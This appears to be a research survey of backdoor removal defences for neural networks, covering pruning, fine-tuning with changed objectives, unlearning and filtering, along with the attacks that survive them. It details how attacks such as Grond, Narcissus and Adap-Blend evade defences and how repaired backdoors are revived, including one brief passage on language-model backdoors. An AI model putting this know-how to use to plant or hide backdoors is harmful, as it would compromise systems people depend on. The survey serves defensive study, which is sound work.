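According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, the scores that Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP give to neurons often agree poorly with the trigger-activated change. The paper estimates that change more directly, in the last layer before the classifier. Let $\hat x_i$ be the representation of clean picture $i$ in that layer and $w_j$ the classifier's weights for class $j$. For each class $k$, the method finds the shortest vector that moves every clean picture into that class:

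$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k .$$

A backdoor makes the attacker's class unusually easy to reach, so the vector for that class should be much shorter than the others, which also identifies the target class. In a backdoored ResNet-18, the vector closely resembled the change that the real trigger caused. Instead of pruning, the method then fine-tunes the network so that adding the vector to clean representations doesn't change its original predictions.

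A defender who has examples of the trigger does not need to estimate it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compares the outputs of a language model's neurons on harmful queries with the trigger to their outputs on queries without it. It then suppresses the neurons whose outputs rise sharply or change sign when the trigger is present.

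## Can fine-tuning with a changed objective repair a poisoned network?

Pruning deletes some neurons and usually leaves the others alone. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, so it could also repair neurons that serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, but it often changes the weights too little to remove the backdoor. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a network with a Blend backdoor for 100 passes through a clean set 5% the size of CIFAR-10's training data. Even with the same step size as in the original training, attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

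### Why clean pictures change so little

A dormant neuron gets no gradient from clean pictures, which is why Fine-Pruning prunes before it fine-tunes. Active neurons get very little. With the standard loss for classifiers, the gradient that reaches the network through its score for class $k$ is

$$p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y],$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to that class and the indicator is 1 for the correct class $y$. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, the gradient at that score has a size of 0.9. At a probability of 0.999, it has a size of 0.001. A backdoored network is already about this confident on most clean pictures.

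Zhu and colleagues measured this in the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer. All the gradients were very small, and they were no larger for the neurons that responded most to the trigger than for the rest. The lengths of the neurons' weight vectors hardly changed.

Whether fine-tuning works also depends on the poisoning rate. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* reports that when attackers had poisoned at least 10% of the data, retraining only the last layer brought attack success below 5%. With 1% poisoned, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the last layer was retrained, and 99.8% of the time after the whole network was fine-tuned. At low rates, clean and triggered features overlap too much for a new last layer to separate them. Larger fine-tuning steps helped slightly against the Blend attack but reduced accuracy too much.

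### Copying a fine-tuned teacher

*Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) adds a loss term that doesn't vanish when the network's answers are correct. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean pictures, then freezes it as the teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on the same pictures while learning to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in a picture each layer responds most strongly.

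To compute the map for layer $l$, NAD squares the outputs of all $C$ channels at each position and adds them up:

$$A(F^l)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i^l|^2 .$$

Squaring emphasises strong responses, since an output of 3 counts nine times as much as an output of 1. With $F_T$ for the teacher and $F_S$ for the student, the full objective is

$$\min_{F_S}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(F_S(x),y\big)+\beta\sum_{l}\left\lVert\frac{A(F_T^l)}{\lVert A(F_T^l)\rVert_2}-\frac{A(F_S^l)}{\lVert A(F_S^l)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2\right],$$

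where $\beta$ sets the strength of the imitation. Dividing each map by its length makes the student copy where the teacher responds, not how strongly.

With a clean 5% of the training data, NAD lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left the average success rate at 37.4%. This difference is surprising because NAD gets its teacher by fine-tuning, so a student can evidently lose more of the backdoor than its teacher did. Against the Trojan attack, for example, fine-tuning left a success rate of 71.8%, and NAD left 19.6%.

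However, Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of ten attacks, NAD left an average attack success rate of 23.7%. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also found that NAD left a non-negligible share of attacks working. Its extension of NAD makes the student copy the relations between different attention maps as well as the maps themselves. The paper reports attack success up to 94.85% lower than with NAD.

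### Unlearning an invented trigger

Another way to get a large gradient is to make the pictures harder. In I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning), Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, search for a single pattern $\delta$ that causes errors on as many clean pictures as possible, then train the network to ignore it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

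Suppose a white square makes the network answer "bird". The defender doesn't know this, but a search for one small pattern that spoils many pictures at once should find something with a similar effect. One step of the method goes as follows:

1. Start with a blank pattern and add it to every clean picture. Adjust it several times to raise the average loss, keeping its length within the limit $C$.
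2. Keep the correct labels, so that a cat with the pattern on it is still a cat. Calculate which change to the weights would lower the loss on these pictures.
3. Correct this calculation for the fact that changing the weights also changes which pattern is worst.
4. Change the weights slightly in the corrected direction. Discard the pattern and begin again.

The correction in the third part is what distinguishes I-BAU from ordinary adversarial training. The full gradient is

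$$\nabla_\theta H+\Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H .$$

A toy case with one weight $\theta$ and a one-number pattern $\delta$ shows what the second term does. Suppose the loss is $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ and $\theta=2$. The worst pattern is $\delta=\theta=2$, where the loss is $\theta^2/2$ and its slope in $\theta$ is 2. If the search stops early at $\delta=1.5$, the first term gives a slope of only 1.5. The loss is still rising with $\delta$ at a rate of 0.5, and the worst $\delta$ grows by one for every unit of $\theta$, so the second term adds the missing 0.5. For a real network the correction is only approximate, but Zeng and colleagues found that their method was much more stable with it than without it.

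Researchers tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the data poisoned and 5,000 clean images. Against seven attacks with one target class each, it reduced attack success from at least 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%. The researchers regard about 10% as chance. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On average, I-BAU took 6.8 seconds to bring attack success below 20%, compared with 80 seconds for NAD.

I-BAU doesn't assume the attacker has a single target class. When seven triggers each had their own target, it reduced average attack success from 98.4% to 13.0%, though accuracy dropped from 86.0% to 77.4%. On traffic signs, it reduced the success of the same kind of attack to 4.2%, and accuracy rose slightly. NAD did badly on traffic signs, with accuracy between 10% and 48% in the single-trigger tests. Zeng and colleagues blame NAD's default settings, which include mirror images of the training pictures,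 even though mirroring a sign can change its meaning.

### Unlearning only the mistakes that two networks share

I-BAU looks for one pattern that works on every picture, but some attacks give each picture its own trigger. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for a separate perturbation for each picture. Any network has many perturbations that fool it, most of them unrelated to a backdoor, and training against all of them lowers accuracy. SAU concentrates on those that fool the original and the repaired network in the same way.

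If the trigger still works after repair, a triggered picture gets the attacker's class from both networks. SAU therefore looks for a perturbation $\epsilon$ that leads both to the same wrong answer. Let $\tilde y$ be the original network's answer to $x+\epsilon$. SAU then trains the repaired network to minimise

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)-\mathbf{1}[\tilde y\ne y]\,\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(x+\epsilon;\theta)\big).$$

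Suppose the original network classifies a perturbed cat as a bird. If the repaired network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9, the second term is 2.3. If that probability drops to 0.1, the term drops to 0.1 as well. The new answer can be any class except "bird", even if it isn't "cat".

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned, the Blend attack succeeded 6.1% of the time after SAU, compared with 14.0% after I-BAU, 84.9% after ANP and 97.7% after NAD. The network repaired with SAU labeled 64.9% of triggered images correctly, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 93.5% to 91.0%.

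Wei and colleagues prove that the risk from the backdoor is at most the risk from such perturbations, if the search covers the trigger. In their experiments, the search could change each colour value by at most 0.2. WaNet's largest change to each picture averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU stopped the attack, and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, where SAU failed. A wider search might find such triggers, but the defender doesn't know in advance how wide it must be.

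### Moving the weights directly

Zhu and colleagues avoid the search for triggers by disturbing the weights. They found that neurons with large trigger-activated changes also tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, applies an existing training technique called sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon),\qquad T_w=\operatorname{diag}\big(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|\big).$$

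The matrix $T_w$ allows larger weights to move further. To a first approximation, the worst disturbance is

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)}{\lVert T_w\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\rVert_2}.$$

FT-SAM disturbs the network's weights, computes the training gradient at the disturbed weights, and applies it to the original ones. If two weights have the same gradient but one is 20 times as large, the disturbance moves the larger one 400 times as far. With FT-SAM, the neurons most involved in the backdoor got the largest gradients, and large weights shrank.

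Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced average attack success from 95.7% to 2.5% and raised average accuracy from 91.2% to 92.1%. The rise in accuracy comes from two clean-label attacks that had reduced it to about 84.5%. For the other eight attacks, FT-SAM lowered accuracy by about half a point on average.

Feature-shift tuning (FST), the method that *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* introduces, is aimed at low poisoning rates. It replaces the last layer's weights $w^{\text{ori}}$ with random ones and then trains the whole network on clean pictures with

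$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(w^\top\phi_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\alpha\,\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert_2=\lVert w^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\phi_\theta(x)$ is the output of the earlier layers. The second term penalises a last layer that resembles the old one. The earlier layers must then rearrange their features to suit the new layer, which separates the backdoor's features from those of the target class. The fixed length stops the network from lowering the penalty without limit by making the weights larger.

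Restarting the last layer from random weights isn't enough by itself. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, a new last layer followed by ordinary fine-tuning left average attack success at 52.6%. Freezing the random layer, so that only the earlier layers could adapt, reduced it to 15.1% but lowered accuracy by almost three points. Across 19 cases on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates from 0.3% to 5%, FST left attack success at 0.5% and lowered accuracy by one point, using ten passes through 1,000 clean images. In the same cases, attack success was 22.1% after a simplified version of FT-SAM, about 21% after I-BAU and 7.9% after ANP.

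### When repair beats pruning

Zhu and colleagues compare several of these methods with pruning. The table gives attack success, then clean accuracy, with 10% of the data poisoned and a clean set of 5%.

| Defence | Blend, CIFAR-10 | Trojan, CIFAR-10 | Ten attacks, CIFAR-10 | Eight attacks, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% / 93.4% | 100% / 93.5% | 95.7% / 91.2% | 89.6% / 56.4% |
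| Fine-tuning | 82.2% / 92.5% | 35.5% / 92.6% | 38.8% / 91.8% | 41.8% / 55.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.3% / 92.6% | 67.7% / 92.2% | 21.7% / 92.1% | 21.0% / 48.2% |
| ANP | 57.4% / 93.0% | 84.8% / 92.7% | 30.1% / 90.8% | 14.1% / 42.3% |
| NAD | 55.0% / 92.1% | 5.8% / 92.2% | 23.7% / 91.5% | 25.0% / 49.1% |
| I-BAU | 6.0% / 88.2% | 0.5% / 89.3% | 5.7% / 88.2% | 60.5% / 52.4% |
| FT-SAM | 4.9% / 92.4% | 4.1% / 92.8% | 2.5% / 92.1% | 1.2% / 52.2% |

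Changing the objective helps most when pruning can't isolate the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ANP's results vary so much because the best pruning threshold differs between attacks. Running FT-SAM after ANP cut Blend's success rate from 57.4% to 2.6% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. ANP's code also works only on the batch normalisation layers of convolutional networks, so *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* could not apply it to a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet. FST reduced attack success on that model to 0.2% but lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 79.7%.

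Fine-tuning with a changed objective lowers accuracy more than pruning does when the search for errors is broad or clean pictures are scarce. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, pruning with ANP and fine-tuning with I-BAU both left attack success below 2%, but accuracy was 93.2% after ANP and 90.7% after I-BAU. With only 100 clean pictures, I-BAU still removed a Trojan backdoor but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 76.9%. Against BadNets, FT-SAM lowered accuracy by 2.9 points with 500 clean pictures but did not lower it with 2,500.

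These rankings vary between studies. Wei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used the same benchmark, architecture and poisoning rate, but the input-aware attack's success rate after I-BAU was 63.4% in one study and 8.9% in the other. The SIG attack's success rate after ANP was 36.4% in one and 97.2% in the other.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues repeated such tests with several independently trained networks. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD cut BadNets' success rate to 5% or below in all 33 cases when the backdoored network's training had ended with shrinking steps, as is usual, but in only 15 of 33 when the step size had stayed constant. Against four other attacks, including Blend, they managed this in only one of 69 cases. SAU and I-BAU also removed BadNets every time, but SAU lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and I-BAU by 3.9. ANP lowered it by 6.5 points, so pruning doesn't always preserve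 accuracy better than fine-tuning.

### Is the backdoor gone or only silent?

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still retain most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by training repaired networks for five more passes over 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, of which between one and ten had the trigger and the attacker's label. They used so few triggered pictures because ten with the BadNets patch would have begun to plant a backdoor even in a clean network.

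The table shows attack success before and after this fine-tuning for a ResNet-18 trained on data that was 5% poisoned. SSBA gives each image its own faint trigger. Exact repair means fine-tuning with the real trigger and correct labels, which a defender normally can't do.

| Network | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
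| Exact repair | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| PAM | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

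The comparison with never-poisoned networks is convincing, because so few poisoned examples can't teach a clean network a backdoor. The repaired networks must therefore have kept part of the old backdoor. Pruning is no safer than fine-tuning, and FST does no better, although all four of its designers were on the team that ran the experiment. The danger is greatest for someone who repairs a network and later adapts it to new data from outsiders, where five poisoned pictures in a thousand could be enough to restore the backdoor.

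Retuning requires access to the weights, but Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired network. They trained a small generator to add a faint perturbation to each triggered picture, so that the repaired network would respond as the retuned one did. This raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average. The perturbations had little effect on pictures without the trigger or on never-poisoned networks, so they seem to exploit what remained of the backdoor. Perturbations prepared for one repair method succeeded 32% of the time on networks repaired with another.

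To find out why exact repair lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored network with those of its repaired version. For the ordinary repair methods, attack success rose by more than 20 points once the backdoored network's share passed half. After exact repair, attack success was still at or below 2% at that point and began to rise only when the share exceeded 80%. The ordinary methods stop as soon as the trigger fails, which leaves the weights close to those where it works.

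Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), keeps pushing the network away from its old weights:

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\left(f\Big(x;\,W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2}\Big),\,y\right).$$

At each step, PAM moves a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored network, computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. The network therefore has to classify correctly even when its weights are moved part of the way back. The training pictures include some with an approximate trigger that another method, BTI-DBF, reconstructs from the backdoored network. Training on these pictures without PAM's step back wasn't enough, since the success rate of the BadNets attack then returned to 100% after retuning.

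PAM's average attack success after retuning was 4.6%, compared with 2.2% for exact repair, and PAM lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. But Min and colleagues used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10. They suggest that defenders choose $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed level, such as 92%. On Tiny ImageNet, PAM lowered accuracy by almost five points, and SSBA's success rate rose back to 14.3% after retuning.

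## Which attacks survive these defences, and why?

Min and colleagues reactivated backdoors that a repair had disabled. Other attacks keep working despite the defence, usually because they break an assumption it depends on. An attacker who knows the defence can plan for this, just as gradient matching can allow for noise in the victim's gradients. Four of these assumptions matter most.

| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | What breaks it |
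|---|---|---|
| A few prominent neurons carry the backdoor | Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP, RNP | A backdoor spread over many neurons, or over neurons that the ordinary task needs |
| The network learns poison faster than clean data | ABL, CBD, HARVEY | Several target classes, or a trigger that is slow to learn |
| Poisoned and clean examples have different internal features | Filters that look for clusters or outliers, confusion training | Triggered pictures with true labels, or a trigger built from the target class's own features |
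| Poisoned examples have wrong labels | DBD, relabelling | Clean-label poisoning |

### Twelve earlier attacks against nine repairs

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* compares 12 earlier backdoor attacks with a new one, Grond, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. The researchers repaired each network with four pruning and five fine-tuning methods, using clean sets no larger than 5% of the training data. The table gives attack success for seven of the attacks and seven of the repairs. DFBA edits a finished network's weights and runs the backdoor through one neuron in each layer.

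| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | I-BAU | FST | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 13.1% | 2.8% |
| Blend | 100% | 99.99% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 58.0% | 8.8% | 100% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 51.7% | 54.2% | 24.0% |
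| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 95.5% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 1.6% | 37.3% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| DFBA | 100% | 0.03% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.9% | 100% | 57.6% | 5.2% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 85.2% | 93.9% | 99.9% | 80.1% |

The 12 earlier attacks and nine repairs make 108 pairings. Attack success ended below 60%, the researchers' threshold for a failed attack, in 84 of them, and below 20% in 68. Every earlier attack failed against at least one repair. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which repair will stop it, but on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM worked against all 12. It brought every attack's success rate below 24%, and ten of them below 6%, while accuracy fell by less than three points each time.

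The defences work less well on larger photographs. The researchers tried eight of the earlier attacks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using a newer convolutional network and three repairs: FT-SAM, I-BAU and CLP. FT-SAM cut the success rates of five attacks to 2.2% or less. It left SSDT, a supply-chain attack whose trigger works only on certain classes, at 76%, Narcissus at 83.4% and AdvDoor at 98.9%.

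AdvDoor's trigger is a faint pattern computed to push pictures towards the target class, and the attack needs access only to data. Its success rate stayed above 61% after all three repairs, so on this dataset an attack could survive them without control over training. FT-SAM was at a disadvantage because the researchers ran it for fewer passes, after its usual settings had reduced accuracy to 46.5%.

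### When no neuron stands out

The pruning-aware attack of 2018 moved a backdoor into neurons that the ordinary task needs. Grond spreads the backdoor across more neurons. Its attacker controls training and ensures that no neuron stands out by the measure CLP uses. With 5% of the data poisoned, Grond's attack success rate was at least 85% after each of the four pruning methods. With 0.5% poisoned, or 250 pictures, it was at least 76.9% after each of the nine repairs.

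The researchers also used knowledge of the real trigger, which no ordinary defender has, to prune the neurons with the largest trigger-activated changes. For ten earlier attacks, they could find a threshold that removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy, but for Grond, removing those neurons reduced accuracy on the ordinary task. This is better evidence that Grond's backdoor is spread across many neurons than the failure of ANP or CLP, which might have picked the wrong neurons.

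*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included some of the same researchers, measured ten attacks again. One measure was the largest channel bound in the network. CLP compares these bounds within each layer. On CIFAR-10, the largest bound was 6.09 in a clean ResNet-18, 3.60 with Grond and 17.8 with DFBA. Grond's low value might itself look suspicious, but the defender would need clean networks of the same kind for comparison.

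DFBA has the opposite weakness to Grond. All four pruning methods cut its success rate below 10%, while I-BAU left it at 100%. Dormant neurons may partly explain this, but not fully, because ordinary fine-tuning reduced DFBA's success rate to 10.1%. Combining pruning with fine-tuning gives a defender a better chance against a concentrated backdoor, but neither step did much against Grond.

Grond is a supply-chain attack, so its results are weaker evidence about attackers who supply only data. The researchers tried to get the same effect by altering only the training images. Their best version succeeded 90.8% of the time before any defence and 5.8% after CLP. This was one attempt, and a better data-only attack may exist, but the result suggests that control of training matters a great deal.

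Grond's spreading step also helped it survive FT-SAM on an InceptionNeXt network trained on CIFAR-10. After FT-SAM, the trigger's success rate was 2.4% without the step and 92.0% with it. CLP left attack success above 96% in both cases, so the trigger alone was enough to defeat CLP on this architecture.

Some repairs work against Grond on other networks. On DenseNet121, FT-SAM reduced the attack's success rate to between 17% and 24%. On a small InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM reduced it to 2.2% and FST to 3.8% when the attacker had computed the trigger on a ResNet-18, but both left it at 90% or more when the attacker had used the victim's architecture. On large vision transformers, ordinary fine-tuning, FT-SAM and FST all left it at 85% or more.

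*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents another backdoor in a network's weights. It lies along a direction in the internal representation that the network needs for its ordinary task, so it should be hard to remove without damaging the network. The paper reports high attack success across the defences it tested. The attacker can make the backdoor harder to remove by accepting a lower success rate.

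### When poison isn't learned quickly

ABL identifies poisoned data by its low loss early in training. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* traces several later training-time defences to the same idea, that poisoned data behaves differently from clean data in the first epochs.

The difference in loss between clean and poisoned examples depends on how many classes the attacker targets. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), the loss on poisoned examples dropped quickly only when there was a single target class. With ten targets, it was higher than the loss on clean examples.

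Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) was designed for attacks with a single target class, which is a serious limitation. With ten target classes, the pictures with the lowest loss would be mostly clean, and ABL would make the network unlearn those. A trigger with ten targets can't send every picture to the same class, but that may not matter to an attacker who only wants stop signs misread.

Some attacks with ordinary triggers are slow to learn as well. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) plots the loss for several backdoors on CIFAR-10 and shows that the network learned some faster than clean data and others more slowly. Its defence, BaDLoss, therefore tracks each example's loss throughout training, removes examples whose loss changes unusually, whether fast or slow, and then trains a new network. BaDLoss assumes less than ABL does, but it still requires poisoned examples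 to differ from clean ones in some way during training.

HARVEY, the 2026 defence that trains a reference network on suspected poison, keeps the assumption that poison is easy to learn and tries to make better use of it. The reference network gives each picture the score

$$C\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability it assigns to the picture's label and $C$ is a constant. HARVEY treats a score below $C/2$ as a sign of poison. It therefore suspects every picture whose label the backdoored network considers more likely than not. An earlier version of the reference network, which still knows something about the ordinary task, then checks the suspects, and HARVEY returns those that look clean to the training set.

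*Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports that HARVEY kept attack success below 2% against six attacks on three datasets. The older methods each failed badly against at least one attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. WaNet still succeeded 55.8% of the time against ABL, the input-aware attack 69.1% against CBD, and Trojan 99.99% against DBD. In the BadNets test, HARVEY discarded about 4,000 clean images along with all 5,000 poisoned ones, but accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 93.3%.

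However, all six attacks had a single target class, which suits HARVEY's assumption. One of its own experiments suggests that HARVEY could fail when its reference network learns the poison poorly. The network holds its loss near a threshold of 0.01 while learning the suspected poison. Raising the threshold to 0.02 made it learn the changing triggers of the input-aware attack less well, and HARVEY then sorted many of the pictures with those triggers wrongly.

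### When poisoned and clean features overlap

Many filters look for poisoned examples by examining the features a trained network computes. The spectral signatures method removes outliers along the direction in which a class's features vary most. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and looks for a group that doesn't belong. Both methods fail when the trigger leaves no visible difference in the features.

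Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, showed that an attacker who controls training can remove much of the difference between a network's internal representations of clean and triggered pictures. They did this with a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. The spectral signatures defence reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate to 1.5% but left theirs at 97.3%. For activation clustering, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%.

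One pruning method reconstructs a trigger and removes the neurons whose average outputs the trigger changes most. In tests, it removed the ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but removing Tan and Shokri's backdoor reduced accuracy to 20%, when random guessing would give 10%. Overlapping features can therefore protect a backdoor from pruning as well as from filtering.

Adap-Blend is designed to create a similar overlap using only data. In the comparison on CIFAR-10, its success rate was still 99.6% after CLP and 67.7% after ANP. RNP removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%. FST reduced attack success to 1.2%, with 90.9% accuracy. This fits FST's design, which forces the features apart instead of relying on an existing separation.

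The attack is less reliable than those figures suggest. Tajalli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, and their Adap-Blend backdoor succeeded 53.9% of the time before any defence. With 0.3% poisoned, it succeeded 87.9% of the time. Adap-Patch, a related attack, showed the same odd pattern, succeeding 30.1% of the time at the higher poisoning rate and 92.2% at the lower. They warn that features can also overlap because the network never learned the backdoor properly.

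They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when clean and poisoned examples form distinct groups and near 0 when the groups overlap.

| Attack | Score at 5% poisoned | Score at 0.3% poisoned | Attack success at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.507 | 0.355 | 100% |
| Blend | 0.473 | 0.276 | 94.8% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.231 | 0.149 | 87.9% |
| Narcissus | 0.491 | −0.007 | 98.9% |

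Narcissus is the most worrying case here. With 150 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded almost every time, and the features of those pictures overlapped completely with clean ones by this measure. With 2,500, the poisoned features were nearly as distinct from clean ones as those of BadNets. A filter that does well on heavily poisoned data could therefore miss the same attack when the attacker uses less poison. But the scores come from two-dimensional maps of the features, so a filter that works on the full representation might still find a difference.

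Confusion training works only if its random labels destroy the ordinary features but leave the trigger's effect intact. Against BadNets, it found every poisoned picture at each of five poisoning rates. Against Grond, it found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned pictures at a 5% poisoning rate, but at 2.5% it found only 115 of 1,250 and also flagged 7,220 clean ones.

Grond reportedly escapes detection by confusion training because its trigger consists of features typical of the target class, so random labels destroy the trigger's effect along with everything else. Confusion training trains its own network on the suspect data, so the attacker's control over the original training should matter little in this test. An attacker who controls only the data might therefore escape detection too with the same kind of trigger.

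An attack that is hard to notice in the pictures, features or weights is often easy to notice in one of the others. WaNet barely changes the picture but leaves distinct features, whereas Adap-Blend does the reverse. Abad and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test a defence on attacks that hide in different ways, instead of on many attacks of the same kind. They describe Grond as stealthy in all three places. But Tajalli and colleagues found no attack that left the smallest traces in all three, and Grond was near the middle of the range in the place where it did worst.

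### When the labels are correct

DBD learns features without labels and then looks for pictures whose labels don't fit. This works poorly if the poisoned pictures are labelled correctly. In the tests of HARVEY on a ResNet-18, DBD discarded the labels of half the pictures in CIFAR-10, and that half contained 50.5% of the poison from a label-consistent attack, about as much as a random half would contain. The attack then succeeded 100% of the time, although DBD had stopped a label-consistent attack in Huang and colleagues' own tests.

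Narcissus, which combines correct labels with a trigger that resembles the target class, is the strongest data-only attack in the comparison on CIFAR-10. Its success rate was 96.54% after Fine-Pruning, 49.18% after ANP, 97.82% after CLP and 94.59% after RNP. It probably survives pruning because the neurons that respond to the trigger also help the network recognise the class. FT-SAM, which adjusts weights instead of deleting neurons, worked best, but the attack still had a success rate of 23.98%, and 54.6% on traffic signs.

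Correct labels don't guarantee that an attack survives. In the same comparison, the label-consistent attack's success rate dropped from 100% to 0.4% after CLP and to 1.9% after FT-SAM. Unlike Narcissus's trigger, its trigger isn't designed to resemble the target class, so that resemblance probably protects Narcissus more than its correct labels do.

Grond allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers also made a dirty-label version with the same kind of trigger. With 5% of the data poisoned, FT-SAM cut the dirty-label version's success rate from 100% to 0% but left the clean-label version's at 80.1%. The researchers conclude that false labels make the backdoor easier to remove. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, however, the dirty-label version still succeeded 99.0% of the time and the clean-label version 76.9%. Any advantage from correct labels evidently depends on the poisoning rate.

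Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, applied clean-label attacks to spiking neural networks. A neuron in such a network adds up its inputs over time and sends out a pulse when the total passes a threshold, so the timing of its inputs affects its output. The data came from event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. The attack changed only the timing of these reports in some recordings of the target class, leaving the labels and the total number of reports at each pixel the same.

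In tests of two kinds of network on three datasets, at least one version of the attack succeeded every time in five of the six combinations. On a set of handwritten digits, 59 altered recordings were enough. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed for the digits but fell by 7 to 14 points on recordings based on CIFAR-10, a drop that a careful defender might notice.

Riaño and colleagues then pruned the least active neurons in a late layer until clean accuracy had fallen by about four points. Attack success didn't change in three of the six combinations. It fell by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others, and the researchers attributed the two larger drops to chance differences between three training runs. Pruning this much did not remove the backdoor in any of the six combinations.

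The proposed explanation is that the network has to learn a clean-label trigger with neurons that clean examples already use, which leaves no dormant neurons to prune. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Pruning can also stop too early against dirty-label backdoors, as it did in Liu and colleagues' traffic-sign test. Testing pruning against a dirty-label version of the same timing attack would show how much the attack's survival depends on clean labels.

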